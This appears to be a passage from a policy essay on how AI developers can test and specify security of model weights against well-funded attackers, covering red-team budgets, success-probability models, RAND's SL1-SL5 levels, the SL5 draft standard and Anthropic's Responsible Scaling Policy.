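The risk of exposure affects which methods a state uses. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) that the most capable attackers usually try simple methods first. If a $50,000 email campaign has a decent chance of working against the developer, the state would be foolish to risk exposing a $50 million component.

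### Three ways to extend the success curve

The developer needs a curve showing an attacker's chance of success at budgets up to $1 billion, but it has tested only at $500,000. Suppose it has established that the chance at that budget is 5 percent, though a single failed attack couldn't establish this. It could extend the curve in three ways.

One is the constant hazard rate that Littlewood and colleagues considered. Another is a hazard rate that falls as attackers use up their best ideas, so that returns diminish. The same formula covers both:

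P(x) = 1 − exp(−(x/m)^k),

where x is the attacker's spending, m depends on how hard the target is, and k sets how quickly returns diminish. With k = 1, the hazard rate is constant. With k = ½, one attacker must spend four times a team's budget to do as well as two independent teams. With k = ¼, the attacker must spend 16 times as much.

The third is a threshold model, in which extra money doesn't help the attacker until it pays for a new method, such as an attack through the $50 million component. Suppose that attack works 80 percent of the time.

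| Model | $500,000 | $5 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance per dollar | 5% | 40% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Diminishing returns, k = ½ | 5% | 15% | 52% | 90% |
| Diminishing returns, k = ¼ | 5% | 9% | 18% | 29% |
| Threshold at about $50 million | 5% | 5% | 81% | 81% |

All four curves give the same probability at $500,000, but at $1 billion they range from 29 percent to near certainty. The threshold curve looks the safest of the four at $5 million, but at $100 million only the constant curve is worse.

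The amount of testing the developer needs depends just as heavily on the model. Say it wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a $1 billion attacker has at most a 10 percent chance of success. With a constant chance per dollar, only the teams' total spending matters. If every attack fails, that total must reach

$1 billion × ln(0.05)/ln(0.9) ≈ $28.4 billion.

By the same ratio of 28.4, a single exercise in which the red team spends $500,000 and fails supports the 10 percent claim only for an attacker with a budget of about $17,600.

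| Model | Failed $500,000 exercises needed | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Constant chance per dollar | About 57,000 | $28.4 billion |
| Diminishing returns, k = ½ | 1,272 | $636 million |
| Diminishing returns, k = ¼ | 191 | $96 million |
| Threshold at about $50 million | No number is enough | – |

Diminishing returns make small tests more informative, because a small budget already buys much of what a large one can. But the developer would have to know k, and choosing ½ instead of ¼ multiplies the bill by almost seven. Tests at several budgets could help estimate k. When the chances of success are small, a $2 million team should succeed about four times as often as a $500,000 team if k is 1, twice as often if k is ½, and 1.4 times as often if k is ¼. However, no test below $50 million would reveal the threshold.

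Some evidence suggests diminishing returns. The AI agents in the previous section gained roughly the same number of percentage points each time their token budget doubled. Going from $500,000 to $1 billion takes 11 doublings, so a gain of five points per doubling would raise 5 percent to 60 percent. Nobody has checked whether the pattern holds over that many doublings, and spending more on tokens buys only more of the same kind of attack.

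RAND's assessment of attack methods is evidence for thresholds. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights or get closer to them, and judges eight of them probably infeasible for its three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two stronger classes. It also describes the classes as points along a continuum. The real curve therefore probably combines both patterns, with diminishing returns while attackers refine existing methods and a steep rise when a new method becomes feasible.

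### Methods a lawful team can't use

The Defense Science Board divides attackers into six tiers, mostly by what they can do about flaws in a system.

| Tier | Attackers | Typical ability |
|---|---|---|
| I | People who rely on others' tools | Use known exploits |
| II | More experienced attackers | Write their own tools for publicly known flaws |
| III | Skilled attackers, often thieves of personal or company data | Find and use unknown flaws |
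| IV | Well-funded criminal or state teams | Find new flaws and write exploits in an organised way |
| V | States | Create flaws in products during design, manufacture or delivery |
| VI | States | Combine hacking with spies and military force, in many operations at once |

A good commercial red team can work at tiers I to III and, with enough money, at tier IV. At tiers V and VI, the attacker can insert a flaw instead of having to find one. The Defense Science Board says such attackers can spend billions of dollars and years of work on this, and that only a few countries could do it in 2013.

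Its main example is a Soviet operation that the Americans called GUNMAN. Between 1976 and 1984, the Soviets got 16 modified IBM typewriters into the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. Soviet engineers had replaced a metal bar inside each one with a look-alike that transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post, which was possible partly because they had free access to the equipment at customs. The Americans began looking only after an allied intelligence service tipped them off, and about 25 engineers then worked six days a week for months, using X-rays, to find the device. A red team hired to test the embassy's security in 1980 could have tested the doors, safes and staff without discovering that the typewriters were bugged.

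More money would not remove most of the limits on a lawful team.

| What a state can do | Why a lawful team can't | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe an employee or place an agent on the staff | A real bribe is a crime, and an agent may need years to gain trust | An employee who cooperates with the team |
| Blackmail or threaten someone | It is illegal and harms the person | The access that person has |
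| Modify equipment before delivery | The supplier and its other customers haven't agreed | A test device in one of the developer's own machines |
| Tap a telephone or internet company's lines | The team has no legal authority | Recorded copies of the developer's traffic |
| Wait for years | The contract ends | Old passwords, documents and access |

As in any assumed breach, the substitutes don't measure how hard it would be for a state to do the work they replace. For example, an exercise with a cooperating employee can't show whether a foreign intelligence service could recruit an employee for $100,000, for $10 million, or at all.

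Some of these methods are also open to much weaker attackers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework from model weights to the techniques behind AI models. The people consulted for it rated human intelligence threats, such as recruiting employees, as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. Techniques are easier to leak than weights, since an employee can simply describe one, so the ratings don't transfer directly to weights. But a red team that isn't allowed to bribe anyone probably underestimates criminals who would, as well as states.

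A state can also spend far longer on an attack than a red team can. RAND says that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, so a state may already have been inside the network for two years when the red team's contract begins. If the team doesn't find the way the state got in, its report will describe the network as secure while the state is stealing the weights.

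RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret. Defense is much harder for a developer whose own country's intelligence services use state power against domestic companies, because those services may not need to break in.

### How well Pentagon red teams represent a state

The US military has more reason than most organisations to have its red teams imitate state attackers, and its auditors and testers have published doubts about how well they do so. GAO found that nearly all the major weapon programmes operationally tested between 2012 and 2017 had flaws that an attacker could use to disrupt a mission. In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

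The Department of Defense sorts threats into nascent, limited, moderate and advanced, and according to the test reports, these teams tended to imitate nascent to moderate ones. An advanced attacker might run a long operation that combines several sources of intelligence, but most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and outside factors cut one to 41 hours. The tests that GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts. One weapon system used its contractor's corporate network, which a state could attack but the testers were not allowed to.

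A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time needed to crack a password isn't a useful measure of security. An attacker who can spend months or years on a system has little reason to care whether cracking the password takes a few hours or a few days. Many other improvements that would show clearly in a short test would also matter little to such an attacker. A defence that raises the red team's effort from 40 hours to 200 might deter a criminal, but it would add only a few weeks to a state's schedule.

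Some programme officials thought the tests were unrealistic because the testers received more information and access than an adversary would have. Test organisations and National Security Agency officials disagreed. They argued that adversaries don't face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra access brings the test closer to a moderate or advanced threat. The testers have the better argument for a system that has to withstand states, though a programme worried only about amateurs could reasonably object.

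The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees these tests, also found that the military's red teams still fell short of the *advanced persistent threat*, according to MeriTalk, which quotes the finding. The term usually means a capable attacker, often a state, that stays in a network for a long time. ExecutiveGov reports that the finding appeared in the office's report for fiscal 2018, which drew on more than 50 assessments. Red teams were having more trouble getting in during some exercises, but the office judged that this improvement was not outpacing foreign adversaries, so defenders who could stop the red team might still have been falling behind those adversaries.

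Later statements describe a shortage of resources. DOT&E said that in fiscal 2023 it had emulated more advanced adversaries in selected exercises and needed more red-team resources to keep up with demand. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that Pentagon testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against several new technologies, including cyber warfare. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for sustained investment in test infrastructure, partly to emulate threats that use AI and other new technologies.

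An office that wants a larger budget has some incentive to stress what it lacks, and none of these statements measures the gap in money or success rates. Still, military red teams presumably know more about state attackers than commercial ones do, so a developer that hires a commercial team should assume the team's gap is at least as large.

### Substitutes for a billion-dollar team

The developer can give the red team some of the capabilities a state would have, as in an assumed breach. It might start with the eight methods that only RAND's stronger attackers can use. Simulating the result of each one in a separate $500,000 exercise would cost $4 million. Testing every pair would take another 28 exercises and $14 million. The total of $18 million is far less than $28.4 billion because nobody has to pay to develop the methods.

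The results would support claims such as "a team with a secret exploit for our login system and $500,000 failed to reach the weights". This claim leaves out how likely a state is to have the exploit. It also covers only $500,000 of work after the login system is breached, whereas a state could assign hundreds of people to the next step. And the developer can simulate only the methods it has thought of. RAND assumes some states have attack methods unknown to outside experts, and it gives examples of methods that states developed years or decades before anyone else discovered them.

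Testing security layers separately helps with unknown methods, because the developer can examine what happens when a layer fails without knowing how it might fail. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a state has a ready method of defeating any given layer. The chance that it can defeat all of them is 4 percent with two independent layers and 0.8 percent with three. If 15 of those 20 percentage points come from something the layers share, such as a supplier or an administrator, the chance is about 15 percent with either two layers or three.

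Expert judgement can in principle cover everything a red team can't test. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and eight senior security staff from leading AI companies. The experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. RAND asked them to correct draft scores and held workshops where they could debate with each other. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the final scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average.

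The experts agreed much more about RAND's three weaker classes of attacker than about the two stronger ones. They agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking by any of them, but their answers varied widely on physical break-ins, supply chains and human intelligence. They were particularly divided over side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like a machine's radio emissions, and over a state's direct access to large numbers of zero-days. Expert judgement is therefore least reliable where the developer needs it most, because a lawful red team can't test most of these methods either.

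More discussion might not resolve this. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they know of by well-resourced states have never become public. An expert who has seen those cases can't describe them to one who hasn't, so the other expert has no good reason to accept their score. Both may also be wrong about a state whose operations nobody has caught. The developer should ask for the range of opinions as well as the central score. A central score of 3 could mean that everyone chose 3, or that half chose 1 and half chose 5, and a cautious developer would respond differently in each case.

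### When a small test applies to a state

If a red team succeeds on a small budget, a stronger attacker could succeed too. RAND defines its attacker classes so that each has all the capacities of the ones below it, so a route that a $500,000 team used is also open to an attacker with $1 billion. Similarly, the two testers who controlled a weapon system after a day showed that a state could do so too. This inference doesn't depend on any model of the success curve. It fails only if the team had help that a state couldn't get, or if the developer has since closed the route.

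The Defense Science Board also extrapolated from red-team results. Small military red teams, working for a short time with tools anyone could download, disrupted exercises so badly that the organisers typically had to restart without the cyberattack. The Board concluded that a determined adversary with far more people, time and money could do much worse. It found no existing measure that could directly determine or predict how secure a system was, and it thought a complete defence against tier V and VI attackers was impossible. It advised relying partly on deterrence and isolating a small force for the most important missions, for example 20 aircraft from a fleet of hundreds.

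A red team's failure to break in is evidence only about attackers who have no more money, time, skill or access than the team had, and even then the strength of that evidence depends on how good the team was. GAO describes a weapon system that kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people with physical access, such as visitors touring a ship. Someone who had seen only the remote test might have concluded that the system could withstand an attack by a state.

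If the red team was strong, its $500,000 failure is still useful evidence to the developer that emails, known flaws and ordinary mistakes no longer offer an easy route to the weights. The state in the earlier example would then have to use its modified component, at a cost of $1.2 million instead of $50,000, and accept a 2 percent chance of losing the ability to use it against every other target. It might decide that the weights are worth that, and probably would for a leading AI model.

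## Attacker cost in the security levels for AI developers

An AI developer can't test itself against a billion-dollar attacker, but it still has to decide which attackers its defences should stop. To give developers and policymakers a shared way of discussing that decision, RAND defined five classes of attacking operation, OC1 to OC5, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the security needed to thwart the class with the same number. The table summarises the classes as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them.

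| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | What the attacker already has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with some limited professional experience | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure. Insiders have far fewer resources but a lot of access |
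| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100, including spies and specialists in physical break-ins | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The same state powers, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades |

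These definitions supply the budget, time, skills and starting access, which make up most of the five-part requirement. OC3 is harder to turn into a requirement because it covers both a crime syndicate with no starting access and a disgruntled researcher with a great deal. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, and its SL3 list includes measures against both. Anyone writing a testable requirement for SL3 would have to specify which of the two attackers it covers.

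The budgets also don't always cover the cost of employing the attackers. RAND's earlier study of exploits put a researcher's salary and overheads at $210,000 a year. At that rate, ten people working for six months cost $1.05 million, which is about OC3's whole budget. A hundred people working for a year cost $21 million, about twice OC4's budget. An intelligence agency may pay less, or charge the salaries to a different account, but a developer that hired a red team to imitate OC4 would need well over $10 million.

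RAND expresses the success probability, the remaining term, only in words:

- SL1 "can likely thwart" amateur attempts.
- SL2 can likely thwart *most* professional opportunistic efforts.
- SL3 can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders.
- SL4 can likely thwart *most* standard operations by leading states.
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the most capable states.

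One reader could take "likely" to mean 60 percent and another 95 percent. The difference matters most at SL4, because the top states can each run more than 100 such operations a year. If three operations target one developer in a year and each has a 20 percent chance of success, the developer has a 49 percent chance of losing its weights that year.

### From expert scores to lists of controls

RAND used its experts' feasibility scores, from 1 to 5, to decide where each control belongs. A control that defends against a method goes into the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for it. Here is how the rule works with invented scores:

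| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Controls start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick an employee into revealing a password | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Bribe an employee | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Modify equipment before delivery | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | SL4 |

RAND then adjusted the lists in several rounds with the experts, partly to add overlapping defences in case some fail. For example, the number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

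Each score describes the most capable attacker in the class and accounts for whether that attacker would accept the method's cost and risk. The assumed victim is an average technology company with only SL1 security, unless the method targets a specific defence. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if reaching them takes several more attacks.

The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to which attacks a level has to address. But the definition of SL3 concerns the chance that an OC3 attacker would steal the weights from a company with every SL3 control in place, and the scores don't measure that. The claim that the SL3 controls meet this definition rests on the experts' general judgement of the finished lists.

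The experts largely agreed on the SL1 and SL2 lists but differed over details of SL3. Some thought the SL3 list would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also agreed more about which controls belonged on each list than about which ones contribute most to security, so a developer that can afford only half of a list gets little guidance on which half to choose.

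RAND calls the lists benchmarks and says they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Its approach is still fairly prescriptive, like that of IEC 62443. RAND argues that organisations that set their own requirements can reach wildly different ideas of what security against a given attacker takes. This may be tolerable when a company risks only its own money, but a stolen AI model could harm many other people. RAND concedes that a prescriptive list can distract a company from its particular needs.

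### Levels for algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same five attackers to define five security levels for *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, add measures to RAND's levels for weights. A developer can choose different levels for weights and insights. For example, it might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

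Attacker cost is a poorer measure of security for insights than for weights. Experts judged several methods feasible even for an OC1 attacker with $1,000 and a few days, including exposed passwords and leaks by former employees. These methods work because someone on the defender's side made a mistake, so a larger budget helps little. The main defence is *compartmentalisation*, limiting how many people and computers hold each insight and how many people know the whole picture.

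An attack's duration can matter more than its cost. Some insights give a developer an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover them or something better comes along, so an OC4 operation that takes its full year to steal one has failed in practice.

The scoring also changed. Twenty experts judged whether each method was feasible, yes or no. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined the answers into a five-point scale, although elsewhere they describe the experts as rating from 1 to 5. If half of the experts say yes, a method presumably scores about 3, even if no expert considers it moderately feasible. The researchers then calculated *gap scores*, which compare the attackers' estimated capability with the estimated strength of the defences, to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. Gap scores come closer than RAND's original scores to estimating whether a defended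 company would withstand an attack, but both the capability and strength estimates are still expert opinion.

### A draft standard for the billion-dollar attacker

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a first draft in March 2026, keeps RAND's attacker almost unchanged. This attacker has 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's existing infrastructure and access.

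The draft specifies controls as additions and changes to NIST SP 800-53, the US catalogue of security controls that high-security organisations commonly use, so organisations that already follow the catalogue can see what SL5 would add. The first version concentrates on controls that take years to put in place, such as secure buildings and hardware with the right protections. A developer that started work on these only after a failed red-team test would have them years too late.

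One of the controls gives the attacker a work factor that anyone can calculate. The weights stay inside *weight enclaves*, isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections, and a physical limit restricts how fast data can leave. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes per second. Copying them out takes

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁵ bytes per second = 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 231 days.

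An attacker with $1 billion has to wait as long as one with $10,000. Like the delay a safe provides, this wait is useful because it gives the defenders 231 days to notice. The attacker could cut the wait to 58 days by compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, or avoid it by carrying a storage device out of the building. The draft therefore also needs guards, searches and rules that require two people to act together.

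The whole set of controls is much less certain to stop the attacker. Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has tampered with. They also don't know whether encryption devices can adequately protect long-distance links between enclaves from a state. Their definition of SL5 keeps RAND's cautious wording that the controls "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

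### From "significant expense" to RAND's SL4

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used attacker cost as a security requirement (Anthropic, 2023). The policy set out *AI safety levels* (ASL), which match a model's dangerous capabilities to the protections it needs. For ASL-3, non-state attackers had to be unlikely to steal the model's weights, and states had to be unable to steal them "without significant expense". The requirement for non-state attackers excluded about ten groups with state-level resources or backing.

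The policy didn't define "significant expense." For the state with the modified network component, the term could mean the $50 million spent on development or the $1.2 million per operation. Either figure could be significant to a company, but perhaps not to a state. Two honest assessors could therefore have disagreed about whether Anthropic met its own test, and no experiment could have settled the disagreement.

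By May 2025, in version 2.2, the test had changed to whether a model was "highly protected against non-state attackers". Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders whom a state had recruited or coerced, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the dangers it associated with these models came mainly from other routes. For example, many people could misuse a model after a widely shared jailbreak, whereas only a few employees might be able to steal one.

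These versions also committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic describes the original policy as a set of if-then commitments that required stricter safeguards if a model passed a capability threshold. Version 3.0, in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's main reason was that a developer that paused alone could fall behind less careful rivals.

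Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Its industry-wide recommendations name different attackers for different capabilities:

| What the AI can do | Attackers its developer should guard the weights against | Suggested security |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
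| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Well-resourced and well-staffed attackers | Roughly RAND SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI | The same, including those backed by top-tier states | Roughly RAND SL4 |

Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally. It would delay its work to meet them if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. It does plan to maintain its ASL-3 protections and to fund ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

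Anthropic's recommendation for automated AI research is hard to reconcile with the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues give a company approaching fully automated AI research as a main reason for building SL5, whereas Anthropic suggests roughly SL4 for a similar capability. The attacker defined for SL5 has a budget of $1 billion, compared with $10 million for SL4. Anthropic also asks for a strong argument that stealing weights won't make even users backed by top-tier states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. RAND didn't design SL4 to stop such a state's top-priority operations, so a developer with SL4 security would have to argue that no hostile state would make the theft a top priority. That argument seems unlikely to hold for a model that can automate AI research.

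Anthropic has also stopped defining future levels by lists of controls, which it found "overly rigid". It prefers to say what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument has to cover. This is closer to the five-part requirement than a list, but it lacks the numbers. The policy describes one team with "millions of dollars available", but that team is trying to build a weapon with the AI, not to steal the weights.

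Neither RAND's benchmarks nor Anthropic's policy sets a minimum budget for a red team or estimates what stealing a particular developer's weights would cost. Anthropic's one measurable goal for testers is for its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined, and it has no equivalent goal for theft.

### A requirement that red teams could test

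SL3 is the highest level at which a developer could realistically pay for a test attack on the scale described in RAND's definition. A requirement for SL3 might read as follows:

| Term | Draft requirement |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Ten experienced intruders, who may use any AI model available to the public |
| Budget and time | $1 million and five months, with labour priced at what an attacker would pay |
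| Starting access | A researcher's laptop and login, the source code and system design, and simulated control of one program of the team's choice |
| Success | The team copies a dummy file, as large and as well protected as the weights, to an outside computer |
| Probability | At most 25 percent per operation, at 95 percent confidence |
| Number of teams | Eleven, from at least four unrelated firms, all of which must fail |
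| Halted attacks | Count as successes, unless the team receives the access it was about to gain and carries on |
| After a success | The developer closes the route and starts again with eleven new teams |
| Expiry | Six months after the last team finishes, or earlier if the developer changes how it stores or uses the weights |

Five months of work by ten people costs $875,000 at the rate above, which leaves $125,000 for tools. That wouldn't buy a good browser exploit, so each team gets simulated control of one program instead. With two independent security layers, as RAND requires at SL3, control of one program shouldn't be enough to reach the weights. The researcher's login accounts for the insiders in OC3 and makes the test harder for the developer than an attack by an outside syndicate.

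With the login, the teams don't have to deceive real employees to get started, so they can also work on copies of the system. Eleven teams attacking one live network in turn would take more than four and a half years. A copy might lack an old server or a careless administrator that the real network has, so an inspector would have to compare the two.

The 25 percent limit is one reading of "likely thwart". To support it, eleven teams in a row must fail, because eleven teams that each had a 25 percent chance of success would all fail only about 4 percent of the time (0.75¹¹ ≈ 0.04). A stricter limit requires more teams, and more developers with good security would fail the test. The last column of the next table shows how often a developer would pass if each team had a 5 percent chance of success.

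| Limit on the attacker's chance of success | Teams that must all fail | Attack budgets in total | Chance that the good developer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | $5 million | 77% |
| 25% | 11 | $11 million | 57% |
| 10% | 29 | $29 million | 23% |

With 11 teams, even this developer fails 43 percent of the time. Allowing one success would be fairer, since the developer would then fail 23 percent of the time, but the test would need 18 teams to support the same 25 percent limit and would cost $18 million.

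Restarting the count after a success also needs a safeguard. A developer with a true rate of 25 percent has a 4 percent chance of passing one series of eleven, but a 19 percent chance of passing at least once in five series, even if its repairs between them make no difference. Developers should therefore have to disclose every series, including failed ones.

The expiry period is short because AI tools may keep making attacks cheaper. If the cost of an attack halves every eight months, an attack that costs $1 million when the tests end will cost about $600,000 six months later. For the $1 million figure to hold until expiry, a developer would have to give each team about $1.7 million.

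### Cost, secrecy and weak teams

Eleven million dollars is a lot to spend on a security test, but not for a frontier AI developer. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so the attack budgets would equal 14 percent of the first and about 6 percent of the second. The actual bill would be higher because red-team firms charge for more than wages. Finding the people may be harder than finding the money, since one series needs 110 experienced intruders for five months and several developers would be competing for them.

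The same design doesn't extend far beyond SL3. Eleven OC4 teams would need 1,100 people and at least $110 million, and eleven OC5 teams would need 11,000 people and $11 billion. They would still lack the state powers that make those attackers dangerous. At SL4 and SL5, developers can only test parts of an attack.

Secrecy is a stronger objection to the test than cost. The test shows the source code and security design to 110 outsiders, any of whom could leak or sell them. In its SL4 list, RAND rightly tells developers to keep sensitive details of the weight security system secret. A developer could reduce the risk by letting the teams work only on its premises and giving the full design to just a few of them, but failed attacks by the other teams would then be weaker evidence of security.

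Publishing the results creates another risk, because attackers learn from a failed test that a $1 million operation can work. The developer could wait to announce the failure until it has closed the route, then publish the terms of the test, the number of teams and the number of successes, while keeping the methods secret. Anthropic's risk reports already follow a similar approach. The public version can omit details that would help attackers, and any outside reviewers see nearly everything.

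The most serious problem is that the developer has an incentive to hire weak teams. Suppose real OC3 attackers would succeed 40 percent of the time, but the developer hires eleven teams that each have only a 2 percent chance of success. The developer would pass 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent if the teams were as good as the real attackers. Readers of the published result couldn't tell which kind of team was used, since both would have ten people and $1 million.

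Someone other than the developer, such as a regulator or an insurer that would have to pay for a theft, should therefore choose the teams. Planted routes and a bonus for reaching the file would help here, as at the hospital, provided the developer had to publish how many planted routes each team found. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports would be a sensible starting point. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their revenue and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. But those rules don't apply to red teams, and many of the best red teams may get much of their income from AI companies.

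### The case for control lists

A control list avoids most of these problems. An auditor can check compliance in weeks, without 110 intruders, and a developer can't pass by hiring an incompetent attacker, though it could still look for a lenient auditor. Lists also cover attacks that no lawful team can carry out, such as recruiting an employee, by requiring background checks and two people for every sensitive action. Engineers can start building from a list today, whereas a test reveals mistakes only after they have built the system.

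As with IEC 62443, though, having every control on the list doesn't show that the attacker named in the level would fail. At least up to SL3, it makes sense for a developer to use the list to decide which controls to build and the test to check whether they work.

Developers could also share the cost by testing the SL3 list together instead of testing each company separately. Five developers with all the SL3 controls could divide the eleven teams among them, each paying $2.2 million. If several teams succeeded, RAND would have good reason to strengthen the list for everyone. If all eleven failed, the result would support the list, but it would be weak evidence about any one developer, which would have faced only two or three teams.
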